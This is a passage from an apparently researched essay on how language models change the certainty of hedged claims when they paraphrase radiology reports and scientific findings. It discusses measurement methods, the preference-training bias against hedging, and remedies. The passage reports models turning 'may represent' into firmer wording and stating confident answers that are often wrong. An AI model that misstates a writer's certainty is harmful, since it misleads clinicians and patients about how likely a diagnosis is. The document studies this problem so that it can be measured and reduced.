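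These scores show that most of the models gave the phrases their usual meanings. They don't show that the models' answers reflected how much readers disagree, because the scoring favors a reader who always gives the typical answer. The models' answers varied much less than people's. The phrases were also everyday ones, so the results provide little evidence about how models interpret "cannot exclude" or "concerning for".

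Results became worse when the model could check the statement. The team used simple true and false statements, such as one about a capital city, and again asked only what the speaker believed. The six best models gave the same phrase a probability 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was especially large for "possible", at 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. On 400 further statements drawn from school science questions, every model except Gemma again gave higher probabilities for true statements, by 6 to 17 points.

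So these models' answers about how sure the speaker sounded partly reflected how likely the statement was. Belem and colleagues give an example in which this may have affected a rewrite. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed something was "probable". The headline about human activity and climate change included "Scientists Conclude", and the one about vaccination and autism included "Study Suggests Possible Link". Neither headline reported the scientists' stated confidence, though most readers would probably welcome the difference between them.

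More recent models also interpret hedges fairly well when asked to compare them. GPT-5.4 mini, which Belem's team used as the judge in its 2026 study of rewriting, agreed with the average reader more closely than a typical reader did. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of doubt in 78.4% of Du and colleagues' clinical snippets.

### Two different tasks

Stating one's own confidence and preserving someone else's are different tasks. Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia", meaning about 30%, and a model given the whole record, which mentions a high fever and a productive cough, estimates 80%. If a doctor asks for the model's own estimate, the answer should be 80%. If she asks for a paraphrase of the report, the paraphrase should still use "possible" or an equally weak term. Substituting 80% would misreport the radiologist, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. A program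 that copied the report word for word would preserve the radiologist's certainty without estimating the probability of pneumonia at all.

Mielke and colleagues built a system that deliberately changed how sure a chatbot's answers sounded while keeping their substance. A faithful paraphrase must avoid such changes, but this one was an improvement because the chatbot was rewording its own answers and its original confidence was unjustified. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) also concerns a model's own claims, comparing how decisively the model states each one with how confident it is internally.

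Hardly anyone has measured both skills in the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appear in both *ConfidenceBench* and the 2026 rewriting study, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for its own answers | 0.145 | 0.367 |
| News rewrites with changed certainty | 66.8% | 75.3% |
| X-ray paraphrases with changed certainty | 27.0% | 24.3% |
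| X-ray paraphrases that sounded surer | 11.4% | 14.8% |

Sonnet was far better than the other model at judging its own answers, but it changed the certainty of X-ray sentences slightly more often. It increased their certainty less often, though, and changed the certainty of fewer news sentences. Two models are too few to show whether judging one's own answers and preserving a writer's certainty are related skills. A hospital that chose Sonnet for its calibration would still find that it changed some of the radiologists' hedges when paraphrasing.

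### Randomness and shortening

Models often strengthen hedges even though they can read most of them, and chance does not seem to explain why. Chat models usually pick each token at random from the more likely ones, so a rewrite might contain "shows" instead of "suggests" by bad luck. Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by repeating the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If randomness caused the changes in certainty, they should have become rarer. Instead, they became 9% to 20% more common, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

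This result makes sense if the firmer wording is often more probable. Suppose a model gives "shows" a probability of 60% and "suggests" 40%. Random sampling would keep the hedge 40% of the time, but greedy decoding would always choose "shows". So the tendency to inflate confidence probably lies in the probabilities themselves, and random sampling sometimes hides it. The team did not run this test on X-ray sentences.

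Shortening is a better explanation, though a partial one. Cutting words can remove hedges, and in the team's regression, rewrites that were shorter relative to their sources raised certainty more often. But after the team controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used, news rewrites still raised certainty more often than paraphrases did. In a simpler check, the team kept only rewrites within one word of the source's length. Among these, several models still raised the certainty of 45% to 55% of the news sentences.

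Shortening a sentence can remove a hedge. Changing "may be" to "is" saves a word, but changing "suggest" to "prove" saves none. A rewrite as long as the original does not completely rule out shortening as a cause, since a model could cut "possibly" and use the saved word for a descriptive detail.

### The model's own opinion of the claim

The ChatGPT headlines suggest that a model might strengthen claims it accepts and weaken those it rejects. Belem's team tested this for the scientific findings by asking each model whether it supported or opposed a claim, and how strongly. They combined the two answers into one score and compared it with how the model had changed the claim's certainty when rewriting it.

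The correlation, measured by Kendall's τ, was about −0.1. If there were no ties, this would mean that the claim the model supported more strongly rose more in certainty in 45% of comparisons and less in 55%. The link is very weak, and in the opposite direction to the one the explanation predicts.

This conflicts with the 2024 results less than it may seem to, because that study included plain falsehoods, whereas the rewriting study used findings from published papers, most of which a model would presumably rate as plausible. If a model rates nearly every claim as mildly plausible, those ratings cannot explain much of the variation between claims. The models in the 2024 study were also older and were asked for numbers. The new test is good evidence that belief does not cause most inflation in ordinary science writing, but a model might still tone down a claim linking vaccines to autism. Nobody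 has run the test on radiology reports, where a model has no prior information about the particular patient but may have learned how common each disease is.

Prior knowledge could also affect rewrites through familiar wording. The team suggests that models change stated confidence more in science than in radiology because their training data contained many similar scientific claims and they default to the usual phrasing. This could happen whether or not a model treats the claim as true, so the correlation does not test this explanation.

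### Habits of genre

Models learn to write from human texts, and science journalism often drops hedges, so imitation of journalists should account for some of the inflated certainty in news rewrites. It does not seem to account for all of it, because the models changed certainty about two to three times as often as human journalists did, though under different conditions. But a model might have learned an exaggerated version of the genre, in which every finding is presented as a discovery.

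News habits cannot directly explain why the models also changed many of the scientific findings they were asked only to paraphrase. The X-ray sentences are also hard to explain this way. Radiology has strong conventions for expressing doubt, and the team counted 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words in its X-ray reports, three times as many as in the scientific findings. A model that had learned to write like a radiologist should keep hedging, yet most of the models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Perhaps the models revert from the radiologist's style to a more general one when asked for new wording.

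This general style may not lack hedges. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. The models' essays contained twice as many markers of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain but does not tie the doubt to any evidence. An invented example is "this is a deeply complex question". The comparison is not quite fair, because only the models were told to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. But it raises the possibility that models express plenty of doubt about a topic in general while removing the "may" from particular claims.

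### Training on human preferences

Companies build a chat model by first pretraining a base model on a huge collection of text. The base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers then train it to imitate examples of good responses. In the next stage, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing dislike hedged answers, this stage could teach the model to avoid hedging.

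Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence for each step. They first gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic multiple-choice questions and, in most of the prompts, asked them to express their certainty. Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of the responses and weakeners such as "I'm not sure" in 14%. The answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time.

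The base version of GPT-3 and the version trained on example responses both produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained on preferences produced more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base models and its finished chat models, although this comparison cannot separate the effect of training on examples from that of training on preferences.

To find out why, the team used an open reward model to score short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers, such as "It's Nouakchott", scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82 and answers with weakeners −1.86. The human choices used to train such reward models showed the same pattern, but only slightly. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% and 2.72%. People therefore slightly preferred plain statements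 to expressions of either doubt or emphatic certainty.

This fits many rewrites, which change "may be" to "is" rather than "is definitely". Readers also treat a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a difficult question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began plainly, about the same share as for answers that began with a strengthener, but only about 10% of those that began with a weakener. A model that deletes a hedge therefore makes a claim sound certain, even if it adds no strengthener.

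It is still a guess that what holds for answering questions also holds for rewriting. Someone who knows that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott has good reason to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". But a person comparing two summaries of a radiology report would have good reason to prefer the one that keeps the radiologist's doubt, if she checked it against the report. One of the four sets of human choices consists of comparisons between summaries, but the published percentages combine it with the others.

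The models' behavior also varies too much for preference training to have a single effect. All the commercial models in the 2026 rewriting study have presumably had some form of this training. Yet GPT-5.4 mostly lowered the certainty of news sentences, and GPT-6-astra softened many claims when Liao and colleagues asked it to prepare paragraphs for peer review. Newer training data may reward caution in some situations, or developers may have corrected for the bias that Zhou's team described.

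### An experiment that could separate the causes

Du and colleagues' results suggest that poor recognition of hedges is at most a partial cause, which leaves writing habits from pretraining and the effects of later training as the main candidates. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' comparison of training stages with rewriting instead of questions would be a good way to separate the two. The experiment needs a family of models with a released version from every stage. Each version would rewrite the same sentences as a paraphrase, a news item and a clinical note. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every version would need the same few examples of faithful rewriting in its prompt.

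| Main cause | Base model | After training on example responses | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits from pretraining | Inflates, most of all in news | Little change | Little change |
| Imitation of example responses | Inflates little | Inflates more | Little change |
| Preference training | Inflates little | Inflates little | Inflates more, in every genre |

The causes may well be mixed, in which case inflation would rise in steps, and the size of each step would be informative. The test sentences should include invented findings, so that a model could not reuse wording it had already read. They should also include as many firm claims as hedged ones, with equal room to strengthen or weaken them, because a drift toward average wording would otherwise look like a preference for certainty. People should judge at least a sample of the rewrites, since a model judge has also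 had preference training and may share the bias under study. Each version of the model should also rate the strength of every hedge in a separate task. If a version rates a hedge correctly but drops it when rewriting, misreading cannot be the reason.

Comparing stages would still leave some doubt, because developers change many things between one stage and the next. A stricter test would give two copies of the same model the same preference training, but leave out of one copy's data every pair in which people rejected the more hedged response. If that copy inflated fewer of the radiologists' sentences, the preference against hedging would be a cause of inflation in rewriting, and developers could reduce the inflation by changing the training data.

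## How faithful uncertainty should be measured

Two studies from 2026 tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 handles doubt in medical text, with seemingly incompatible results. Belem and colleagues found that when the model rewrote the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, certainty changed in 3.4% of the sentences they could match with the original. Du and colleagues found that when it rewrote hospital documents for patients, only 34% of the diagnoses it kept still had their original level of certainty. A hospital might let the model rewrite reports unsupervised if it saw only the first result, but would probably forbid it after seeing only the second.

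### Why the same model did so well and so badly

| | Belem and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Findings sections of X-ray reports, about six sentences each | Six kinds of hospital document, 572 words on average |
| Request | A paraphrase or a numbered list in plain language | A plain-language version for the patient |
| What counts | Every sentence with a match in the original | Diagnoses with a hedge or negation, if the rewrite still names them |
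| How the team detected changes | A model judge compared the matched sentences | A program assigned each diagnosis to one of five levels |
| Result | 3.4% changed | 34% unchanged |

Belem and colleagues' 3.4% is a share of all sentences, including the firm descriptions that make up most of a findings section. If each report had only one hedged sentence, the minimum in their sample, and all the changes were to those sentences, the model would have changed about 22% of the hedged sentences (3.4% × 6.33 sentences per report). The figure would be lower if reports had more hedged sentences or if some of the changes were to firm ones.

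The mix of sentences also explains much of a gap within Belem and colleagues' own results. In their test of single sentences, half of which sounded uncertain, the same model changed the uncertainty of 29.1% of the sentences it paraphrased and 20.1% of those it simplified, an average of 24.6%. If only the uncertain sentences changed, and their share fell from half to about one in six, as in a whole report, the rate would fall to about 8%. That is still more than twice the 3.4% found for whole reports. The model may change less when it has the rest of the report, or the judge may miss changes when it first has to find matching sentences in two longer texts.

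Du and colleagues also set a harder task. They let the model reorganize a long document freely and told it to use a calm and supportive tone. Belem and colleagues limited each paraphrase to the original number of sentences, or asked for one observation per sentence in the original order. These limits make claims easy to match, but they also discourage the model from merging claims, which can easily separate a hedge from its diagnosis.

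How hedges are detected may matter most. The four outcomes that Du and colleagues publish for Haiku's patient versions account for only 84% of the diagnoses kept, the lowest total for any model and task. Some of the remaining 16%, and some of the diagnoses counted as flat assertions, may contain hedges that the model reworded and the program missed. For example, the main table of cues includes "may" on its own, but the full list has only longer phrases such as "may be" and "may represent". A program that used the full list would find no hedge in "You may have pneumonia" and could record a flat assertion.

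The totals give some support to this suspicion. With plain prompts, the unexplained share was higher in the patient versions (13% to 16%) than in the handoff summaries (8% to 10%), as we would expect if everyday wording caused scoring errors.

Only the partial shifts and the added hedging, which together make up 5.1% of the diagnoses kept, required the program to find a different cue in the rewrite. Haiku changed certainty about 5% of the time if all the flat assertions and unexplained cases were faithful rewordings, and 66% of the time if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the range overlaps with the 0% to 22% that Belem and colleagues' result allows for hedged sentences, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Checking 100 of the flat assertions by hand would show what share are false alarms, to within about 10 percentage points. That would be more useful than testing another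 model with the same program.

### Why similarity scores miss a lost hedge

BERTScore, the automatic measure of similarity in meaning that Du and colleagues also calculated, uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It then finds the closest match for each word in the other text. If *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) is the similarity between word *i* of the source and word *j* of the rewrite, then

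*R* = average over source words of maxⱼ *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

*P* = average over rewritten words of maxᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

and the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a model deletes "possible" from a ten-word sentence and changes nothing else. If the other nine words match perfectly and the closest match for "possible" has a similarity of 0.6, then *R* is 0.96, *P* is 1 and the score is 0.98. A faithful plain-language version would probably score lower because it would replace several medical terms, so a developer who chose by score would pick the version without the hedge.

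Across all of Du and colleagues' models, tasks and prompts, BERTScore ranged only from 82.0% to 86.5%, while the share of diagnoses that kept their level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%. BERTScore tended to be higher when models kept more hedges, perhaps because a model that copies more words also copies more hedges. But two sets of handoff summaries had nearly identical scores, 84.65% and 84.64%, even though 46% of diagnoses kept their level in one set and 56% in the other.

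Other similarity measures have the same weakness. When Belem and colleagues had models make scientific findings sound more or less certain, the typical edit changed two to four words. On a measure that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, the median similarity between the original and altered versions was still close to 1.

### Measuring certainty directly

Checking text against a list of cues takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and makes it easy to see why a sentence was flagged. It works well when a rewrite should keep the original words, as in a grammar correction. When the wording is supposed to change, the list has to contain every phrase people use to express doubt. Belem and colleagues cite work by Pei and Jurgens, who found that counting hedges did worse than a trained model and captured only part of the certainty in scientific sentences.

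Pei and Jurgens's trained model from 2021 scores several aspects of certainty separately, such as how a sentence frames a finding and how probable it makes the finding sound. For each aspect, it estimates the probability that the sentence is certain, that it is uncertain, and that the aspect is absent. Belem and colleagues subtracted the "uncertain" probability from the "certain" one to get a score from −1 to 1. For findings that the language models had deliberately weakened, the framing score fell by a median of 0.75 and the probability score by 1.93. For strengthened findings, the median change in both scores was close to zero.

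The reason is that the scores saturate. When "demonstrate" became "definitively prove" in one finding, for example, the scorer's probability that the finding was certain rose only from 98.86% to 99.76%. Converting the scores to log-odds might recover some of the lost information, since on that scale the change is as large as one from 50% to 83%. But a scorer that responds so weakly to inflated certainty is a poor choice for testing whether a model inflates it.

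A similar scorer, trained on Wührl and colleagues' ratings, made stranger mistakes on X-ray sentences. It recorded the largest possible increase in certainty when "would be difficult to exclude" became "hard to rule out", but no change when a heart that "appears top normal in size" (at the upper limit of normal) became "a normal size". The model judge scored both pairs more sensibly, although Belem and colleagues chose these examples because the two methods disagreed.

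A model judge avoids saturation by comparing the texts directly, and Belem and colleagues' judge matched the average reader better than a typical reader did. But a judge's answers only rank differences in certainty. "Clearly more certain" could describe a rise from 10% to 40% or from 60% to 95%, so a judge can show how often a model changes certainty but not how far a reader's estimate would move.

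### Turning phrases into probabilities

Rabaey and colleagues developed a method that does produce probabilities. They wanted to label reports for training other systems, but it could also score a rewrite. They used the 42 hedge phrases that occurred at least ten times in their chest X-ray reports. For each of the 861 pairs of phrases, four language models each compared ten pairs of real sentences, with the diagnosis masked, and chose the sentence in each pair that sounded more certain. The researchers treated these 34,440 comparisons as matches in TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, to give every phrase a strength μ. "Most likely" had the highest strength, 43.44, and "less likely" the lowest, 7.07.

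Two radiologists then read ten sentences with each of these two phrases and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. Their averages were 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely". The team drew an S-shaped curve through the two points:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89))).

A phrase with a strength of 35, for example, gets a probability of 71%.

The order of the phrases is fairly reliable. Six doctors compared 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. The probabilities are less reliable, because two radiologists set both ends of the scale and the shape of the curve determines the values in between. If the radiologists had put "less likely" at 10% instead of 17%, a phrase that now gets 50% would get 42%.

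The method rates a new sentence by comparing it with sentences containing phrases of similar strength, which costs about 4.5 cents. Someone checking a rewrite could rate both versions and subtract. However, the ranking contains radiologists' phrases, so it may work less well for the everyday wording of patient versions. It also covers only tentative findings, so if a rewrite changes "may represent" to "is", the researcher has to choose a value for the new wording, such as 1.

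Asking readers is slow, but only this method measures what people believe after reading. Researchers would randomly give some people the original and others the rewrite, and ask each for the percentage chance of disease. Nobody should see both versions, because the first answer would influence the second. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study needs about 100 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference for a single sentence. A study of hundreds of sentences would need a faster method for most of them.

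### Faithfulness to a model's own confidence

Research on how models express their own uncertainty has a formula that compares certainty claim by claim. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For a response that makes the claims *A*₁ to *A*ₙ,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*ᵢ) − conf(*A*ᵢ)|.

The decisiveness, dec, is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the response. The confidence, conf, is the model's own. To estimate it, the team asked the model the same question another 20 times and counted the contradictions:

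conf(*A*) = 1 − (answers that contradict *A*) / 20.

Suppose a model answers "He was born in 1961", and 8 of the 20 new answers give a different year. The model's confidence is then 0.6. If readers take the plain statement as certain, its faithfulness is also 0.6. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.9. Neither score depends on whether he was born in 1961.

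Faithfulness, unlike calibration, applies to each answer separately, as Yona, Geva and Matias point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). A model that is confident and wrong can still be faithful, and they call such an error an "honest mistake".

A simple average of the scores would favor models that are usually confident, since these lose little by never hedging. The 2024 paper therefore sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and gives each group equal weight. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A model that never hedges has a faithfulness equal to its confidence *v*, so its cMFG is about

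∫₀¹ *v* d*v* = 0.5.

With an ordinary prompt, the five models in the 2024 paper scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none hedged. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models to do better on this measure, interprets 0.5 as the score for decisiveness that is unrelated to confidence. That does not hold for every such strategy. A model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would score

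1 − ∫₀¹ |0.5 − *v*| d*v* = 0.75.

This is better than any result in the 2024 paper, yet users could not tell from the hedges which answers to doubt. A high cMFG is therefore convincing only if decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence. The 2024 paper reports this check for two of its best results, where the correlation was weak.

Later studies have mostly kept the formula and applied it more widely. *MetaFaith* (2025) used prompting to improve faithfulness by up to 61%, and found that methods for calibrating models against the facts tended to make them less faithful to their own confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares decisiveness and confidence sentence by sentence, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does so for each step in a model's written reasoning.

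The study of reasoning models also changes the average, taking it only over the range of confidence that a model uses. This avoids groups with hardly any answers, but it makes the baseline depend on that range. A model whose confidence ran from 0.6 to 1 would score 0.8 without ever hedging, so scores for models with different ranges are hard to compare.

### Replacing the model's confidence with the source

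In a rewrite, the certainty to preserve is the source's:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*ᵢ in the rewrite) − dec(*A*ᵢ in the source)|.

Asking the model for the same rewrite repeatedly measures how consistently it words the claim, not how sure the radiologist was. If it rewrote "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia" 20 times out of 20, the original formula would give it a confidence of 1 and count the unhedged claim as perfectly faithful.

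The new formula covers only claims that appear in both texts and ignores the direction of each change, so researchers should report omitted hedges and direction separately. A word-for-word copy scores a perfect 1, so they should also check that the rewrite did what the user wanted, such as making the text easier to read.

Grouping claims by decisiveness matters as much for rewrites as it does for a model's own answers. Suppose a report makes nine claims with a decisiveness of 0.95 and one with 0.5, and a model rewrites all ten as certain. The average gap in decisiveness is (9 × 0.05 + 0.5)/10, or 0.095, so the faithfulness is about 0.91 even though the rewrite has removed the only real doubt in the report. Scoring the firm and hedged claims separately and then averaging the two scores gives (0.95 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.73. Belem and colleagues' 3.4% is an ungrouped average over mostly firm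 sentences.

### From "may represent" to "consistent with"

To compare the methods on a single change, suppose a model rewrites "The opacity may represent pneumonia" as "The opacity is consistent with pneumonia." Following Wang and colleagues, let a Beta distribution describe how readers interpret each phrase, with Beta(5, 5) for "may represent" and Beta(18, 2) for "consistent with". These distributions are illustrative and do not come from a survey, though their means roughly fit the radiologists' ratings. The means are 5/10 = 0.50 and 18/20 = 0.90, so the rewrite raises readers' average estimate by 0.40.

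The effect on decisions could be larger than this suggests. If doctors treat when they think pneumonia is at least 75% likely, about 5% would treat after reading the original and 97% after reading the rewrite.

| Method | Result for this change |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' levels | "Possible" becomes "probable", a partial shift toward certainty |
| Belem and colleagues' distortion rate | One changed sentence, whether the judge calls the difference slight or clear |
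| BERTScore | A small drop, as for most changes of a few words |
| Faithfulness formula | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 |

Even the difference in means can miss a change. If the model instead wrote "there is a 50% chance of pneumonia", readers' estimates might follow Beta(50, 50). The mean would still be 0.50, but the standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, so the rewrite would have added precision that the radiologist never expressed. The earth mover's distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves, detects this change. It is about 0.08 for the change to "50% chance" and 0.40 for the change to "consistent with".

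### The same words, a different probability

A model that copied "may represent" exactly would get a perfect score from all of these methods, but a patient could still misunderstand the phrase. In the survey that Ridley describes, the median radiologist took it to mean a probability of 26–50%, and the median patient took it to mean 51–75%. The midpoints of these ranges are 38% and 63%.

To separate this problem from the effect of rewriting, let *b* be the probability that the radiologist had in mind, and *r*(*x*) a typical reader's estimate after reading text *x*. With *x*ₒ for the original and *x*ₘ for the rewrite,

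*r*(*x*ₘ) − *b* = [*r*(*x*ₘ) − *r*(*x*ₒ)] + [*r*(*x*ₒ) − *b*].

The first bracket is the effect of the rewrite, and the second is the misunderstanding that the original would have caused anyway. If the radiologist means 30%, but patients estimate 60% after reading the original and similar patients estimate 70% after reading the rewrite, then the rewrite caused 10 points of the 40-point error and the radiologist's own phrase caused the other 30.

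The two effects can also offset each other. If a plain-language version leads patients to say 35%, it lowers their estimate by 25 points and cuts the error from 30 points to 5.

### Choosing what to compare

| Purpose | What to compare | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or paraphrasing for another expert | The rewrite and the source's words | A model judge on matched claims, with hedged and firm claims counted separately |
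| Conveying an opinion that the source words vaguely | The rewrite and the writer's belief | Ask the writer for a probability before the rewrite |
| Informing patients | The reader's belief and the writer's | Ask separate groups who read the original or the rewrite |
| Judging how well reports predict disease | Stated probabilities and outcomes | Check many reports against a better test |

The source's wording is the natural standard for routine checks, because a program can compare the original with the rewrite for every report without anyone having to ask the author. It is a weaker standard when a phrase is ambiguous, as "not excluded" is, because a rewrite can be compatible with the phrase and still misstate what the author meant.

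A rewriting tool on its own should not be judged by outcomes, because that would reward it for deleting the hedges of radiologists who hedge too much. When a doctor asks the model for its own diagnosis, outcomes are the right test, and the faithfulness formula can then measure whether the model's hedges match its confidence.

A hospital that wants to give patients simplified reports should use more than one of these comparisons. A model judge could check every rewrite for changed or missing hedges, and a radiologist could review the ones it flags. Before introducing the tool, the hospital should also ask a sample of patients how likely they think the disease is after reading a rewrite, since a rewrite can pass every wording check and still mislead them.

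## What reduces the change and what readers do with what remains

The easiest way to protect a writer's hedges is to ask the model to keep them. This reduced the changes in both 2026 rewriting studies, but many remained.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate", and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average distortion rate for the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

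The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation in about the same proportion, so the models still inflated more often than they deflated. Only the third changed the balance. With all three, the inflation rate for paraphrases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the deflation rate fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. It seems the request has to mention certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly found that a general request for accuracy did not stop most models from broadening the conclusions of research papers.

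The average change in certainty can hide errors when a model overstates as often as it understates. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, raising the certainty of 20 by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowering 20 others by the same amount. The average change is zero, but 40 sentences misstate the writer's certainty. These errors don't cancel out in practice, since one patient might have an unnecessary operation because "possible appendicitis" became "likely appendicitis", and another might be sent home because "likely" became "possible". A consistent bias would be easier to correct for, because readers who knew that a model always overstated certainty could discount what it wrote.

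The remaining 40% may overstate the problem. The paraphrasing prompt still included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which ruled out the safest way to follow the new instruction. But the news prompt had no such ban, and its final rate was just as high. The model judge also flags some changes that aren't there. An early version wrongly flagged 13% of faithful rewrites in the team's controlled test. If the judge made the same error here and missed no real changes, the true rate for paraphrases was about 43% before the new instruction and 31% after it. The team did not test the instructions on X-ray sentences.

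Du and colleagues tested a longer set of instructions on clinical documents. They told the models to use only information in the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, avoid turning hedged statements into definite ones, and preserve the meaning and level of detail as closely as possible. The table gives percentages of the diagnoses that each model kept.

| Model | Version | Same level, plain prompt | Same level, added instructions | Flat assertion, plain prompt | Flat assertion, added instructions |
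|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Handoff | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Handoff | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Handoff | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Patient | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

The share of diagnoses that kept their level of certainty rose by 12 to 19 percentage points in the handoff summaries and by 7 to 10 points in the patient versions. The models also left out fewer diagnoses. As a result, the share of all original diagnoses that reached the next clinician with their certainty intact rose from 23–24% to 33–42%. For patients, it rose from 11–18% to 16–24%.

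There was little sign that warning the models only against definite statements made them too cautious. With this warning, they added hedging to at most 2.0% of the diagnoses they kept, compared with at most 2.2% under the plain prompts.

Because the team added all these instructions at once, it is unclear how much the one about hedges contributed. A model told to preserve the level of detail will probably copy more of the source, and the scoring program detects copied hedges more reliably than reworded ones, so some of the measured improvement may not be real. This would also help explain why the patient versions, which had to use plain language, improved less.

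### Remedies beyond the prompt

Both teams suggest stronger remedies, but neither tested them. The smallest would be to add a few examples of faithful rewriting to the prompt. An example could show that "may represent" can become "could be" but not "suggests".

A stricter rule would be to copy every hedge word for word and rewrite only the text around it. A simple program could enforce this by listing the hedges in the source and rejecting any rewrite that omits one. The rule would have to cover both the hedge and what it qualifies, since a model could otherwise keep "possible" but move it from the pneumonia to the fluid beside it. The program would also miss any hedge it wasn't set up to recognize, such as "or".

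Copying hedges should work well when one doctor writes for another. It is less suitable for patients, who barely distinguished "consistent with" from "may represent" in the survey Ridley describes. A patient version could quote the phrase and explain it, but someone would have to check the explanation.

#### Rejecting rewrites that change the certainty

A model judge could compare each claim in a rewrite with its source and reject the rewrite if the certainty had changed. The early judge's error rates allow a rough estimate of how well this would work: 9% for strengthened findings, 1% for weakened ones and 13% for matching pairs. Suppose a model produces 100 rewrites, of which 20 inflate certainty, 20 deflate it and 60 preserve it. The judge would accept

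20 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.87 ≈ 54

of them, and only about two of these would have changed the certainty. The share of changed rewrites would fall from 40% to about 4%, and the model would have to try again with the other 46 sentences.

I expect a smaller benefit in practice, because the test pairs contained deliberate changes, which are probably easier to detect than accidental ones. Retrying may also fail repeatedly on the same sentence if the model is strongly biased toward the firmer wording. When no attempt passes, the safest choice is to keep the original sentence. The judge would also have to check for hedged findings that the model left out.

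Developers who use a judge to select rewrites cannot use the same judge to measure how many still change the experts' intended uncertainty, because it has already accepted all of them. They would need human raters or an unrelated judge.

#### Training

Developers could also train a model to preserve certainty, either by having it imitate faithful rewrites or by showing it two rewrites of the same sentence and rewarding it for preferring the faithful one. Belem and colleagues have already produced roughly this kind of data by making controlled edits to scientific findings, which gave each finding an equally certain version, a stronger one and a weaker one. But the researchers who checked a sample agreed poorly on which pairs were equally certain, so the examples of faithful rewriting would contain errors. The reward would also have to depend on something besides certainty, such as readability,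 or the model could earn it by copying the source.

Zhou and colleagues suggest changing the preference data that companies use, for example by adding responses that express doubt and by making annotators aware of their bias against such responses. They warn that swapping the labels on existing comparisons could introduce new biases. Their proposals concern how models answer questions, so they might not work for rewriting.

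#### Numbers, scales and review by the author

A numerical probability is easier to preserve in a rewrite than a phrase. If a radiologist wrote "may represent pneumonia (about 50%)", a program could check that the rewrite kept the figure, and the model could use simpler words around it. A defined scale, such as Memorial Sloan Kettering's lexicon, could serve the same purpose if it accompanied the report. Neither rewriting study tested these approaches.

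Radiologists may not have a figure in mind, which is also an objection to a lexicon. A range such as 30% to 60% would be more honest than a single figure. Readers may also struggle with numbers, which Zhou and colleagues describe as hard for users to interpret, and this is a reason to keep the words next to the number.

Only the author knows what an ambiguous phrase such as "not excluded" was meant to convey, which gives author review an advantage over any automatic check. But reviewers can miss a great deal, as the two radiologists in Horr and colleagues' study did.

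Showing the author each sentence that a judge has flagged, next to the original, would probably help. By the earlier estimate, between one in nine and one in four X-ray reports would contain a flagged sentence. This is manageable work, though the author would also need a list of any hedged findings that the rewrite dropped.

### How readers respond to confident wording

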